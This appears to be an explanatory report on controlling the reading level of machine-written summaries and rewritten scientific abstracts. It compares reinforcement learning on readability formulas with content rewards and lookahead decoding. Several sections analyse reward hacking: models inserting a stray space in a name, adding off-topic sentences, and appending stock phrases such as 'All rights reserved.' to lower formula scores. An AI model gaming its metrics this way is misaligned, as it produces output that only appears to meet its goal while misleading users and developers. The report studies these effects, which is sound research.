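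Both models' summaries were less accurate when they were easier to read. The researchers link this to paraphrasing. Easier summaries copied less of the article's wording and gave fewer specific details, and other work has found that summaries become less accurate the more they depart from the source's wording. Replacing a precise phrase with a simpler one gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

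The researchers checked whether easy summaries were simply short ones. They found no very short or very long summaries overall, and most methods produced summaries close in length to the reference summaries at the same level. Only the RL model drifted away from those lengths. The supervised baseline had learned typical lengths by imitating the references, but the reward did not encourage the RL model to keep them.

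The paper prints both models' complete summaries of two articles. The RL summary was longer in seven of the eight pairs, and the RL summaries averaged 54 words against 38 for the baseline. Two articles are too few to establish the average over a test set, but they show that a summary can become longer and still lose some of the main points.

### One article at four requested levels

In one of these articles, the footballers Neymar and Dani Alves and Neymar's sister Rafaella watch Barcelona's basketball team beat Real Madrid 85-80 on a Thursday night. Real stayed ahead of Barcelona in their Euro League division on points difference. The article also covers football news, including Brazil's 1-0 win over Chile at the Emirates Stadium in London the previous Sunday. The article has an FRE of 45.7.

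The table gives the score of each model's summary, the reward that such a score earns for that request, and the number of words.

| Requested FRE | Baseline FRE | Reward | Words | RL FRE | Reward | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60.7 | 0.01 | 36 | 72.5 | 0.22 | 54 |
| 70 | 56.0 | 0.38 | 36 | 65.2 | 0.89 | 55 |
| 50 | 45.5 | 0.90 | 34 | 54.5 | 0.90 | 43 |
| 30 | 42.6 | 0.45 | 32 | 54.5 | 0.05 | 43 |

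All four baseline summaries report the basketball result and that Real remained top of the division. The versions for requested scores of 90 and 70 differ only in using "Barca" or "Barcelona", which changes the Flesch score by 4.7 points. None of the four RL summaries mentions the standings, and all of them include the Chile match, which is unrelated to the basketball.

When the requested score is 90, the RL summary ends with "Ney mar's side are four points clear at the top of La Liga", which is true according to the article but off the subject. The sentence has 14 syllables in 13 words, so it scores as extremely easy on the Flesch formula. The summary scores 72.5 with this sentence and would score about 63 without it, compared with 60.7 for the baseline, so most of the improvement comes from adding it.

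The stray space in "Ney mar's" appears in the published summary, and also in the one for a requested score of 70. It turns one two-syllable word into two one-syllable words. The reported score of 72.5 matches a count that treats the pieces as separate words, and removing the space would lower it by about two points. The space may be a random glitch, and training may have reinforced it. Either way, the reward favours the space even though it misspells the name.

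The RL summaries for requested Flesch scores of 50 and 30 are identical, so the model failed to respond to a 20-point difference in the request. The same text earns a reward of 0.90 for one request and 0.05 for the other. It also wrongly places the result "in the Euro League basketball match at the Emirates Stadium", which is the football ground where Brazil played Chile. At 50, this summary earns the same reward as the baseline's, which has no such mistake.

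The other article is about American senators who asked FIFA, football's governing body, to take the 2018 World Cup away from Russia. The RL summary with a target score of 30 says that England will probably not bid for the 2026 tournament after failing to qualify for 2018, but the article refers to a failed bid to host the 2018 tournament. The summary with a target of 90 is ambiguous about whether Russia or the tournament had a role in the Ukraine crisis. It also scores 72.8, below the baseline's 79.1, so the average gain at that target hides cases where RL lowered the score.

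The models without reinforcement learning made mistakes too. The baseline's easiest summary of the FIFA article attributes FIFA's view about the timing of a decision to the senators. CategoryInstruct's summary of the basketball article for an 11-year-old describes Neymar and Alves watching "with their sister Rafaella", which wrongly implies that they are brothers.

### The cost of simplifying and the cost of training on the score

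These last errors came from models trained only on examples, and such models also lost information when asked for very easy text. The uncontrolled summariser had an informativeness rating of 30.2. At a requested score of 90, the easiest level, CategoryInstruct fell to 25.6 and the supervised baseline to 21.2. Reinforcement learning on the score then lowered the baseline to 7.9. Of the total drop of 22 points, about 9 came with simplification learned from examples and about 13 with reinforcement learning.

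Simplifying text through prompting alone can also reduce its overlap with a human-written summary. In an example from Bhojwani and colleagues, GPT-4o's ordinary summary of a passage about a parliamentary committee had an FRE of 53, and the version from their repeated prompting had 88. ROUGE-1, which measures the share of words in common with a human-written summary, fell from 0.61 to 0.41. They conclude that meaning drifts after about two rounds of simplification, but the evidence is weak. Articles that need three or four rounds are the hard ones, which would score worse anyway. The combined score they base this on also averages 0.55 and never exceeds 0.73, although their own formula gives 0.88 for the example above.

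Splitting the 22-point drop this way overstates the loss caused by training on the score. The RL summaries requested at 90 were also easier to read than the baseline's, with an FRE of 77.8 against 67.6, and any text that easy would show some of the extra loss. A fairer test compares summaries that came out about equally easy, whatever level the user requested.

| Model and request | FRE reached | ROUGE-L | Informativeness | Readability rating |
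|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 90 | 67.6 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 33.4 |
| CategoryInstruct, 11-year-old | 65.7 | 36.9 | 25.6 | 27.0 |
| RL, 70 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 21.8 | 31.1 |
| Supervised baseline, 70 | 57.7 | 38.3 | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| RL, 50 | 53.5 | 35.0 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Supervised baseline, 50 | 48.4 | 38.6 | 31.9 | 22.8 |

In the top three rows, where FRE is around 65, readers rated the RL summaries about as informative as the baseline's and a little less informative than CategoryInstruct's, though that difference is within the uncertainty. ROUGE-L was 2 to 4 points lower for the RL model, which could be partly because its summaries differed in length. At this reading ease, there is little sign that training on the score removed more content than simplification did.

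The lower three rows show a clearer extra loss of content. The RL summaries for a request of 50 fall between two sets of baseline summaries in FRE, but they score 5 to 8 points below both on informativeness and more than 3 points below both on ROUGE-L. Readers did find the RL summaries easier, so losing content brought some ease that FRE does not measure. But the baseline had already reached the requested score of 50, so the request did not call for this simplification.

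The reinforcement learning model's summaries reached an FRE of 78 only when the requested score was 90, and no supervised model produced summaries at a matching score. The nearest comparison is the third method, which leaves the supervised baseline unchanged and steers each summary towards the requested score during generation. At the same request, its summaries reached a higher FRE of 83.2, with an informativeness rating of 16.3 and a ROUGE-L of 30.8, against 7.9 and 28.6 for reinforcement learning. A good part of what the RL model lost at 90 was therefore avoidable, even for text that easy.

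## Mixing in a content reward, or steering the text as it is written

In the same news study, Ribeiro and colleagues tested two remedies for the lost content. One adds a reward for staying close to the article. The other is the steering method, which kept more information than reinforcement learning when the requested readability score was 90.

### Adding a content reward

The content reward is BS-Fact, the BERTScore precision of the summary against the article. It measures how well the summary's words match the article's on average, so it needs no human-written reference. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used it to guide a summariser in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, because it agrees well with human judgements of accuracy and is quick to compute.

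BS-Fact falls when a summary contains something unlike anything in the article, but not when it leaves out a main point. A summary that gives only a few minor facts in the article's own words can therefore score very well. This means BS-Fact protects accuracy better than informativeness, which reinforcement learning (RL) had damaged most.

The combined reward is w × readability reward + (1 − w) × BS-Fact. The table gives the results on validation articles for four values of w.

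| Weight on readability | Weight on BS-Fact | Gap | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.869 | 33.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 13.3 | 0.877 | 33.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 15.2 | 0.879 | 35.4 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 15.2 | 0.879 | 35.4 | 0.64 |

With 0.65 of the weight on content, the model followed the requested level no better than with no readability reward. Its gap of 15.2 is also close to the supervised baseline's 15.1 on the test articles, so training had not improved its control over the level. The last two rows are the same on every measure, which suggests that the two runs ended with nearly the same model.

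The content reward did little to improve accuracy either. FactCC stayed between 0.64 and 0.65, a difference too small to be meaningful, because Ribeiro and colleagues report two FactCC scores, 0.54 and 0.56, for the same standard lookahead settings on validation articles.

ROUGE-L rose by less than two points, reaching only 35.4 even with all the weight on content, while the supervised baseline averaged 37.4 on the test articles. The comparison is rough because the two sets of articles differ, but it suggests that some of the lost overlap came from this RL training in general and not from the readability reward. Neither reward includes the summary's length, so a drift in length may be one cause.

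### Why a weighted sum can tip to one side

A reward affects training only through differences between drafts. If every draft earns nearly the same content reward, that reward has little influence, however large its weight. *SAW* (2026) describes training a model to call software tools, with equal reward weights on correctness and format. The correctness reward levelled off early and its relative spread fell almost to zero, while the format reward kept varying.

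In the news study, BS-Fact outweighed the readability reward, the opposite of what this reasoning implies. The readability reward runs from 0 to 1, while BS-Fact ranged only from 0.918 to 0.953 across the ways of generating news summaries that Wan and colleagues compared.

The KL penalty may be part of the explanation, because it does not shrink with the readability weight. With the full readability reward, a KL divergence of about 6.7 cancels the gain from training at a requested score of 90. With a readability weight of 0.35, a divergence of 2.3 is enough, so the incentive to move away from the baseline is much weaker. This explains weaker control but not its complete disappearance, which may also reflect chance in a single training run.

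Another possibility is that one reward is easier to earn. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped during that time. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

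In the news study, the content reward was probably easier to increase than the readability reward. A summariser can raise BS-Fact by copying phrases from the article, but the test articles all have a Flesch score below 50, so copying moves a summary's score away from a requested 70 or 90.

Adding rewards together in GRPO can also hide a gain in content. Suppose a group has two drafts, and each can earn one point for readability and one for content. If one draft earns nothing and the other earns one point, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other draft earns both points, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues avoid this by normalising the rewards separately before adding them. The news study used PPO, so this problem does not explain its result.

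Depending on the shape of the trade-off, a weighted sum of readability and content scores can also fail to favour a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a model can write three summaries of an article. One scores 1 for readability and 0 for content, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise always totals 0.4, while one of the other two totals at least 0.5. If the compromise scored 0.7 on both, it would win at any readability weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

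The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot improve in one quality without getting worse in another. Where the front bends inwards, as it does when the compromise scores 0.4, changing the weights makes the best choice jump from one end to the other. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) shows this on an artificial problem, where 100 runs of a weighted sum found only extreme solutions. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the same point about language models with several rewards.

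In the news results, the run with a readability weight of 0.65 landed between the extremes on both the gap and BERTScore, which does not look like a clean jump. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt this explanation. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) proves that, with a KL penalty in each objective and under some regularity conditions, every point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model for each set of weights, which a real run may not do. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that in practice no fixed weights find the best trade-offs for a language model, and adjusts the weights during training instead.

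Even in the ideal case, equal changes in the weights do not produce equal changes in the result. Jiang and colleagues compare the weight to a dial that moves the model along the front at an uneven speed. A developer who tries only four settings, as the news study did, may miss the range where most of the change happens.

Liu and colleagues also tested a length reward that the model earned only if its answer was correct, whatever the weight on length. With their separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The equivalent for summaries would be to give the readability reward only when the content score passes a threshold.

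### How lookahead decoding works

Lookahead decoding works while the model writes, so it needs no reward training. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted it from Wan and colleagues, who had used it to make summaries more accurate. For each candidate for the next token, the program

1. takes the logarithm of the probability that the supervised baseline gives the candidate;
2. has the model continue the summary from that candidate for 20 more tokens;
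3. computes the Flesch score of the extended text;
4. adds a bonus that is larger the closer this score is to the request.

The formula is

log probability + w × (1 − |FRE of the continuation − requested FRE|)

and if there are several continuations, the program uses the best one. It also keeps the three most promising partial summaries as it goes, a technique called beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues set w at 25. That presumably means they divide the Flesch scores by 100, since otherwise a single point would outweigh almost any difference in probability.

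Suppose the requested Flesch score is 90 and the model gives "defeated" a probability of 0.5 and "beat" a probability of 0.2. If the continuation after "defeated" scores 78, its total is −0.69 + 25 × 0.88 = 21.3. If the continuation after "beat" scores 84, its total is −1.61 + 25 × 0.94 = 21.9, so the program ranks "beat" higher. A token whose continuation scores ten points closer to the request can outrank one that is 12 times as probable.

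Looking further ahead helps, because a few words give little information about how long the sentence will be. Increasing the number of future tokens from 3 to 20 reduced the average gap from 6.1 to 4.5 and raised ROUGE-L from 33.1 to 33.7.

### Lookahead compared with reinforcement learning

| Requested FRE | Lookahead FRE | Lookahead gap | RL gap | Lookahead ROUGE-L | RL ROUGE-L | Lookahead informativeness | RL informativeness |
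|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 83.2 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 70 | 67.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 35.1 | 33.2 | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 23.7 |
| 30 | 31.9 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 26.1 |

Lookahead came closer than the RL model to the requested Flesch score at every level. It also wrote harder text when asked, which the RL model hardly did. At a requested score of 90, Lookahead was rated 4.9 points below the supervised baseline for informativeness and the RL model 13.3 points below, a difference of 8.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.2. Most of the RL model's loss was therefore not necessary to reach a high Flesch score.

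For the basketball article, with a requested score of 90, lookahead produced a 36-word summary that scored 77.1. It is shorter and easier to read than the RL model's summary, and unlike that summary, it says that Real are top and omits the unrelated Brazil match. But it blurs a fact by putting Real top of "the Euro League", when the article says they are top of their division.

Lookahead did worse on other measures. The coherence scores come from UniEval.

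| Requested FRE | RL FactCC | Lookahead FactCC | RL coherence | Lookahead coherence | RL readability rating | Lookahead readability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| 70 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 29.5 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 30.0 | 22.1 |

At 90, lookahead's summaries had the highest Flesch scores, but people rated them less readable than the RL model's summaries and the baseline's, which were rated 33.4. The differences are not much larger than their uncertainty. But the instructions told the judges to look for shorter and more common words, shorter sentences and simpler grammar, which should have favoured lookahead. Its weak coherence may have made the summaries harder to follow.

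At a request of 30, lookahead made the baseline's summaries harder to read, lowering their FRE from 41.1 to 31.9, and FactCC still fell from 0.65 to 0.54. Forcing a text to hit a particular score can therefore make it less accurate, whether the text becomes easier or harder to read. For an article about the 2018 World Cup, the lookahead summary for a request of 50 scores 50.4, but it says senators urged FIFA to "move the event to 2018", when they wanted it moved out of Russia.

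Lookahead does not have to reduce accuracy. When Wan and colleagues used it with BS-Fact as the only signal on XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the share of summaries that people judged free of factual errors rose from 43.5 to 56.5 percent. On both XSum and the news collection that Ribeiro and colleagues used, people also rated the lookahead summaries the most informative of five methods, although these summaries had among the lowest ROUGE-L scores.

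Lookahead is slow because the model writes many continuations that it then throws away. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the model completed the whole summary at each step and took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 seconds when it picked the most probable token each time. They then trained a second model to imitate the lookahead summaries. It took 0.49 seconds and kept a little over half of lookahead's reduction in one automatic measure of factual errors. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the same step for readability but did not try it.

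### Where reinforcement learning fell short of the best trade-off

Ribeiro and colleagues also mixed BS-Fact into the lookahead score, with the same four weightings.

| Weight on readability | Weight on BS-Fact | Gap | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.874 | 33.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 6.7 | 0.877 | 36.0 | 0.59 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 9.3 | 0.879 | 37.3 | 0.63 |
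| 0 | 1 | 16.2 | 0.882 | 38.7 | 0.68 |

Here each shift of weight towards content widened the gap and improved all three other measures, so a developer could choose a point in between. The steps are uneven, as Jiang and colleagues' account predicts, and removing the last 0.35 of readability weight produces 61 percent of the total change in the gap. The result is probably smoother because lookahead applies the weights directly to each choice of token, while in reinforcement learning they act only through a long training run.

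These figures are the best evidence that the RL model was not on the Pareto front. Compare the RL model trained only on readability with lookahead at a readability weight of 0.35. Both start from the same supervised baseline, and the validation results are:

- gap of 9.3 for lookahead, 11.9 for RL;
- BERTScore of 0.879 for lookahead, 0.869 for RL;
- ROUGE-L of 37.3 for lookahead, 33.8 for RL;
- FactCC of 0.63 for lookahead, 0.64 for RL.

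Lookahead does better on the first three measures and is effectively tied on FactCC. The supervised model could therefore already produce summaries closer to both the request and the human references than those RL training led to. Lookahead's advantage might be smaller at a request of 90, since the figures are averages over all requests, or on coherence and human ratings, which Ribeiro and colleagues do not report for the mixed versions.

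### Cheaper steering and its limits

More recent methods steer the text without writing out continuations. A small second model scores the text so far with each candidate token added, and these scores shift the main model's choice of next token.

Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, steered replies this way for conversation practice in Japanese, using a classifier that estimates a sentence's level from its opening words. Six university students, mostly beginners, judged 36 replies from each method. They could understand 39.4 percent of the replies when the model had only a simple prompt and 83.3 percent with steering. The researchers set the classifier's weight to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 because fluency got sharply worse above 0.9.

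Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, replaced the difficulty level with a prediction of how long readers will look at each word. They generated short stories steered towards easier text, towards harder text, or not at all, then tracked the eyes of 24 readers. Reading times moved in the intended direction, though slowing readers down was easier than speeding them up. For native speakers, word length and how many people know each word explained the whole effect. The easier stories tended to have longer sentences, so the prediction, unlike a readability formula, did not reward splitting sentences. At steering settings beyond 3 in either direction, the stories sometimes became highly repetitive.

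Neither study can show whether steering removes information, because a conversation or an invented story has no source text to compare it with.

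## Scientific abstracts rewritten for a lower school grade

In *Science out of its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Clark and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to rewrite scientific abstracts for readers without a college degree. Their reward kept growing as the text got easier, whereas the news summariser's reward was highest when it hit the score in its prompt. With the Automated Readability Index (ARI) as the only reward, training broke down. They then replaced the formula with a large reward for common words and a small one for short sentences.

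### The supervised baseline

The texts come from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a US journal that covers most fields of science. Since 2012 it has required authors to add a significance statement, a short summary of the work for scientists in other fields. Wang and Clark (2024), in *Simplifying Scholarly Abstracts for Accessible Digital Libraries*, collected 3,430 abstracts with their statements and kept 200 pairs for testing. They fine-tuned several small models to turn an abstract into its statement, instructing them to write in plain English for middle school students.

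Significance statements are only slightly easier to read than abstracts, with an average ARI of 18.1 against 18.9, and their words are slightly longer. Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, learned to write at 15.5, well below the statements it was imitating. Wang and Clark suspect that its output was easier to read than the statements because it had earlier been trained on ordinary text. Average sentence length fell from 25.4 words to 20.6, which accounts for about 2.4 of the 3.4-grade drop from the abstracts. The fine-tuned models seldom replaced a technical term with a plain one. They copied it, left it out or, at worst, made up a new one.

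This fine-tuned Gemma-2B is the supervised baseline for the reinforcement learning experiment. Stronger models could already do better from a prompt alone. GPT-4o, given the same instruction and no examples, rewrote the same test abstracts at an ARI of 8.5. But Wang and Clark wanted a small model that a library could run cheaply on its own computers, to keep readers' requests private.

### Training on ARI alone

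In pilot runs, Wang and colleagues used ARI as the only reward. The model's rewrites shrank to very short summaries, some of them a single sentence. Training was unstable and kept collapsing, and texts that scored as easier often still contained many technical terms. Wang, Clark and colleagues report similar results with other training settings in *Improving scholarship accessibility with reinforcement learning*, a shorter account of the same work.

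The formula helps explain why the texts got so short. ARI does not measure how much a text covers, and a single sentence can leave out the methods and materials that a full abstract has to name. Short texts also have more extreme scores, because each word affects the score more. The best-scoring drafts in a batch will therefore often be short, and training makes such drafts more probable.

A KL penalty does little to prevent the model from ending a summary after one ordinary sentence. Such a summary differs from the baseline only where it stops, and the text before that can be what the baseline would have written.

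### How a stock phrase lowers the grade

In many runs the model also learned to end its rewrites with web text such as "All rights reserved." or "(show more)". The table shows the effect of adding each phrase to an abstract of eight 20-word sentences averaging 5.2 characters per word. The calculations count only letters as characters and treat each phrase as a sentence.

| Phrase added at the end | Words per sentence | Characters per word | ARI | Change |
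|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.20 | 13.1 | |
| "(show more)" | 18.0 | 5.19 | 12.0 | −1.1 |
| "All rights reserved." | 18.1 | 5.21 | 12.2 | −0.9 |
| "(PsycINFO Database Record)" | 18.1 | 5.24 | 12.3 | −0.8 |

Adding "All rights reserved." to a text of 160 words in eight sentences lowers its Automated Readability Index (ARI) by 0.90, nearly a full school grade, although the sentence adds no information. Its words are longer on average than those in the rest of the text, which raises the ARI by 0.04, but the average sentence length falls from 20 words to 18.1, which lowers the ARI by 0.94.

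To get the same gain by simplifying the text instead of adding the phrase, the model would have to remove about 31 letters from the other 160 words. Changing "colossal" to "big" removes five, so it would need about six changes of that size, and each could introduce a scientific error. The phrase has an even larger effect in a short text, lowering the ARI by two grades when it follows three 20-word sentences. Adding it a second time to the longer text lowers the ARI by another 0.7.

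Even without reinforcement learning, the supervised baseline sometimes ended its output with "(PsycInfo Database Record (c) 2021 APA, all rights reserved)", a credit line from a psychology database that appears nowhere in its training pairs. Wang and Clark guessed that the model had picked up the line in its earlier training on web text. They called it "benign cheating" because it tended to appear when the abstract was already fairly easy.

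After reinforcement learning, database notes appeared even on abstracts where the baseline had not added one. Wang and colleagues treat "(show more)" and "All rights reserved." as text introduced by the training. But the baseline's credit line already included the words "All rights reserved", so training may have favoured a shorter version of that line. The full credit line, as a nine-word sentence, would lower the example's ARI by only 0.6.

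### Splitting the formula

Wang and colleagues dropped ARI and rewarded two things separately, following a 2021 proposal by Riddell and Igarashi:

reward = 4 × (word frequency − 10) − w × (words per sentence)

Word frequency here is the natural logarithm of how often each word occurs per billion words of English Wikipedia, averaged over the words of the text. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, which makes "big" about 90 times as common. For words outside the 100,000 most common, a regression estimates frequency from the word's length and letter sequences. Wang and colleagues kept the weight on word frequency at 4 and trained four models, with w at 0.05, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.2.

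In scientific prose, word frequency is a better guide to difficulty than word length because much jargon is short. One of the test abstracts is about Hv1, a channel that lets protons through cell membranes. ARI rates "Hv1" as easier than "cell" because it has only three characters. A frequency-based reward treats "Hv1" as difficult because it is rare, so a model can raise its reward by replacing it.

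The weights also give the model much less incentive to shorten sentences. In the ARI formula, cutting one word from the average sentence lowers the score as much as cutting 0.11 characters from the average word. In the split reward with w at 0.2, the same cut raises the reward as much as making the average word 5 percent more common. With w at 0.05, it raises the reward only as much as making the average word a little over 1 percent more common.

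When Wang and colleagues set w to 0.5, the model began adding stock phrases within the first few hundred training steps and training collapsed, as it had with ARI. ARI also uses a coefficient of 0.5 on sentence length.

A standard result about KL penalties shows why the weight matters so much. If adding a phrase raises the reward by g, and the penalty has weight β, the optimal model multiplies the baseline's odds of adding the phrase by e^(g/β). Suppose the baseline ends one text in 100 with "All rights reserved.", that β is 0.2, as at the start of these runs, and that the phrase leaves the average word frequency unchanged. For ARI, suppose the reward is the negative of the grade.

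| Reward | Gain from the phrase | Odds multiplied by | Share of texts with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, w = 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Split, w = 0.1 | 0.19 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Split, w = 0.2 | 0.38 | 6.6 | 6% |
| Split, w = 0.5 | 0.94 | 112 | 53% |
| ARI | 0.90 | 92 | 48% |

Real training does not produce exactly the best possible model, and the one-in-100 starting rate is invented. The calculation still fits what Wang and colleagues saw, with the phrases appearing in only some outputs at the four lower weights and dominating the outputs at 0.5. In the calculation, a lower weight also reduces the problem without removing it, because adding the phrase still increases the reward.

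### Two other safeguards

The baseline tended to keep discussing the implications of the research until it hit the length limit mid-sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore set a limit of 241 tokens, the length of the longest significance statement in the training set, and gave a fixed low score to any draft that had not ended by then. This penalty teaches the model to finish, but it does not prevent the one-sentence summaries seen in the pilot runs, because those also end before the limit.

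The weight of the KL penalty varied during training. It started at 0.2, rose when the model's divergence from the baseline exceeded a target of 8, and fell when the divergence was below that target.

The divergence penalty restrained the model only weakly. At a penalty weight of 0.2, a divergence of 8 reduces the reward by 1.6 units, while the model with w at 0.2 gained about 2.6 units by using more common words and shorter sentences. The penalty weight could only move between 0.15 and 0.25, and by at most 0.2 percent per update, so it needed at least 112 updates to rise from 0.2 to 0.25.

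### Two routes to the same grade

The table gives the results on the 200 test abstracts. Basic words are those on a list of about 1,500 words that the broadcaster Voice of America uses for learners of English.

| Model | ARI | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words per sentence | Characters per word | Word frequency | Basic words per 100 others | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 77 | 0.64 |
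| ARI reward | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 84 | 0.64 |
| Split, w = 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 108 | 0.62 |
| Split, w = 0.08 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 20.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 98 | 0.64 |
| Split, w = 0.1 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 98 | 0.64 |
| Split, w = 0.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 99 | 0.63 |

The ARI-trained model and the best split-reward model ended within a tenth of a grade of each other, but the ARI coefficients show that they reached those grades in different ways.

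| Model | Grades gained over the baseline | From shorter sentences | From shorter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI reward | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Split, w = 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Split, w = 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 |

The parts do not add up exactly because Wang and colleagues report word length to one decimal place, and each tenth of a character changes the score by about half a grade. The difference in sentence length is more certain. Shorter sentences accounted for about 70 percent of the ARI-trained model's gain and half of the gain with w set to 0.2.

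The ARI-trained model used shorter words than the baseline, but they were barely more common, and the difference was not statistically significant. The split-reward models used words that were 1.6 to 2.2 times as common as the baseline's. In the eye-movement study, word frequency was more closely related to reading speed than ARI was, so the split-reward models' gains are more likely to make reading easier, though no one tested their abstracts on readers.

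Wang and colleagues describe the result as a fall from postgraduate to high school level. That is true of the ARI score, 12.5, which is about the last year of high school. But the same texts have a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 14.0, which is college level on the scale that Wang and colleagues use.

The split-reward models also wrote less. Token counts for the test abstracts work out at about 193 tokens per rewrite for the ARI-trained model and 127 to 154 for the others. The ARI-trained model in the table often reached the length limit before completing a text, whereas the pilot runs had collapsed into short summaries. Wang and colleagues found that the split-reward rewrites were shorter than the baseline's and often more complete, because they ended properly instead of running on about implications.

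### Which words the training changed

To see what training had changed, Wang and colleagues checked how highly the supervised baseline ranked each token in the trained model's rewrites, given the same preceding text. They called a token unshifted if it was the baseline's first choice, marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

| Model | Tokens in all rewrites | Marginal | Shifted |
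|---|---|---|---|
| ARI reward | 38,614 | 2,303 (6.0%) | 183 (0.5%) |
| Split, w = 0.05 | 25,333 | 2,564 (10.1%) | 354 (1.4%) |
| Split, w = 0.08 | 27,464 | 2,297 (8.4%) | 274 (1.0%) |
| Split, w = 0.1 | 30,833 | 2,468 (8.0%) | 311 (1.0%) |
| Split, w = 0.2 | 26,928 | 2,406 (8.9%) | 346 (1.3%) |

Between 88 and 94 percent of tokens were the baseline's top-ranked choice, so changing roughly one token in ten was enough to lower the reading level by two or three grades. Wang and colleagues conclude that the split reward led to more word changes than ARI did. They attribute this to ARI's large reward for short sentences, which they say discouraged the search for simpler words.

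All five models made about the same number of marginal changes, 11 to 13 per abstract, so the ARI-trained model's percentage is lower mainly because its texts were longer. It did produce fewer shifted tokens, 183 compared with 274 to 354 for the other models.

In the split-reward models, marginal changes were concentrated at the start of the rewrites and shifted tokens towards the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models introduced the subject in simpler words and then shortened the discussion of implications. However, the stock phrases also come at the end, and this method would barely detect them. Once the model has written "All", the baseline would probably also predict "rights reserved", so the phrase would add one shifted token and two unshifted ones. Some of the late shifts may therefore be the start of a stock phrase.

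### Stopping before the decline

Wang and colleagues chose favourable points in training for the results in the table. They trained each kind of model several times, saved copies (checkpoints) along the way, and compared these by ARI and BERTScore on 200 validation abstracts. Typically the ARI of the rewrites levelled off and then fell sharply, as if the text had suddenly become much easier, while the spread in word frequency between sentences rose sharply. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was lowering ARI at the expense of meaning, and reported the checkpoint just before these changes.

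Training can be stopped early when word difficulty varies too much between sentences. A text that mixes sentences of everyday words with sentences of jargon has probably acquired stock phrases, and Wang and colleagues set the warning level at a spread of about 0.6. They also tried adding the spread to the reward to discourage the phrases directly. This had little success, and they suspect the signal was too indirect for the model to learn from.

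The share of rewrites with stock phrases rose steadily throughout training, so even a checkpoint from just before the sharp fall produces some. All the split-reward models had this fault to some degree.

The choice of checkpoint also makes the ARI reward look safer than it was. The ARI-trained model in the table added no stock phrases, but Wang and colleagues say it "happens to miss this characteristic". Other runs with the same reward often produced the phrases, and later checkpoints deteriorated quickly. A developer who trained on ARI once and kept the final model would probably have got a much worse model than the one in the table. Wang and colleagues do not report how many runs failed, so readers cannot tell how much each reward's results depended on luck.

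### The evidence that quality held

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains did not reduce language quality or faithfulness. Their main automatic evidence is BERTScore, which was between 0.62 and 0.64 for every trained model, compared with 0.64 for the baseline.

The average BERTScore would have been much the same even with stock phrases in every text. Adding "All rights reserved." to a 160-word rewrite with a BERTScore of 0.640 would lower its score only to 0.634, even if the three words matched nothing in the reference. If one rewrite in ten had the phrase, the average would fall by less than 0.001.

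Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tested evaluation metrics by adding up to five unrelated sentences to summaries of scientific papers. ROUGE-L and other measures of word overlap fell with each added sentence. BERTScore's correlation with the number of added sentences was undefined, which happens when scores do not change or are missing.

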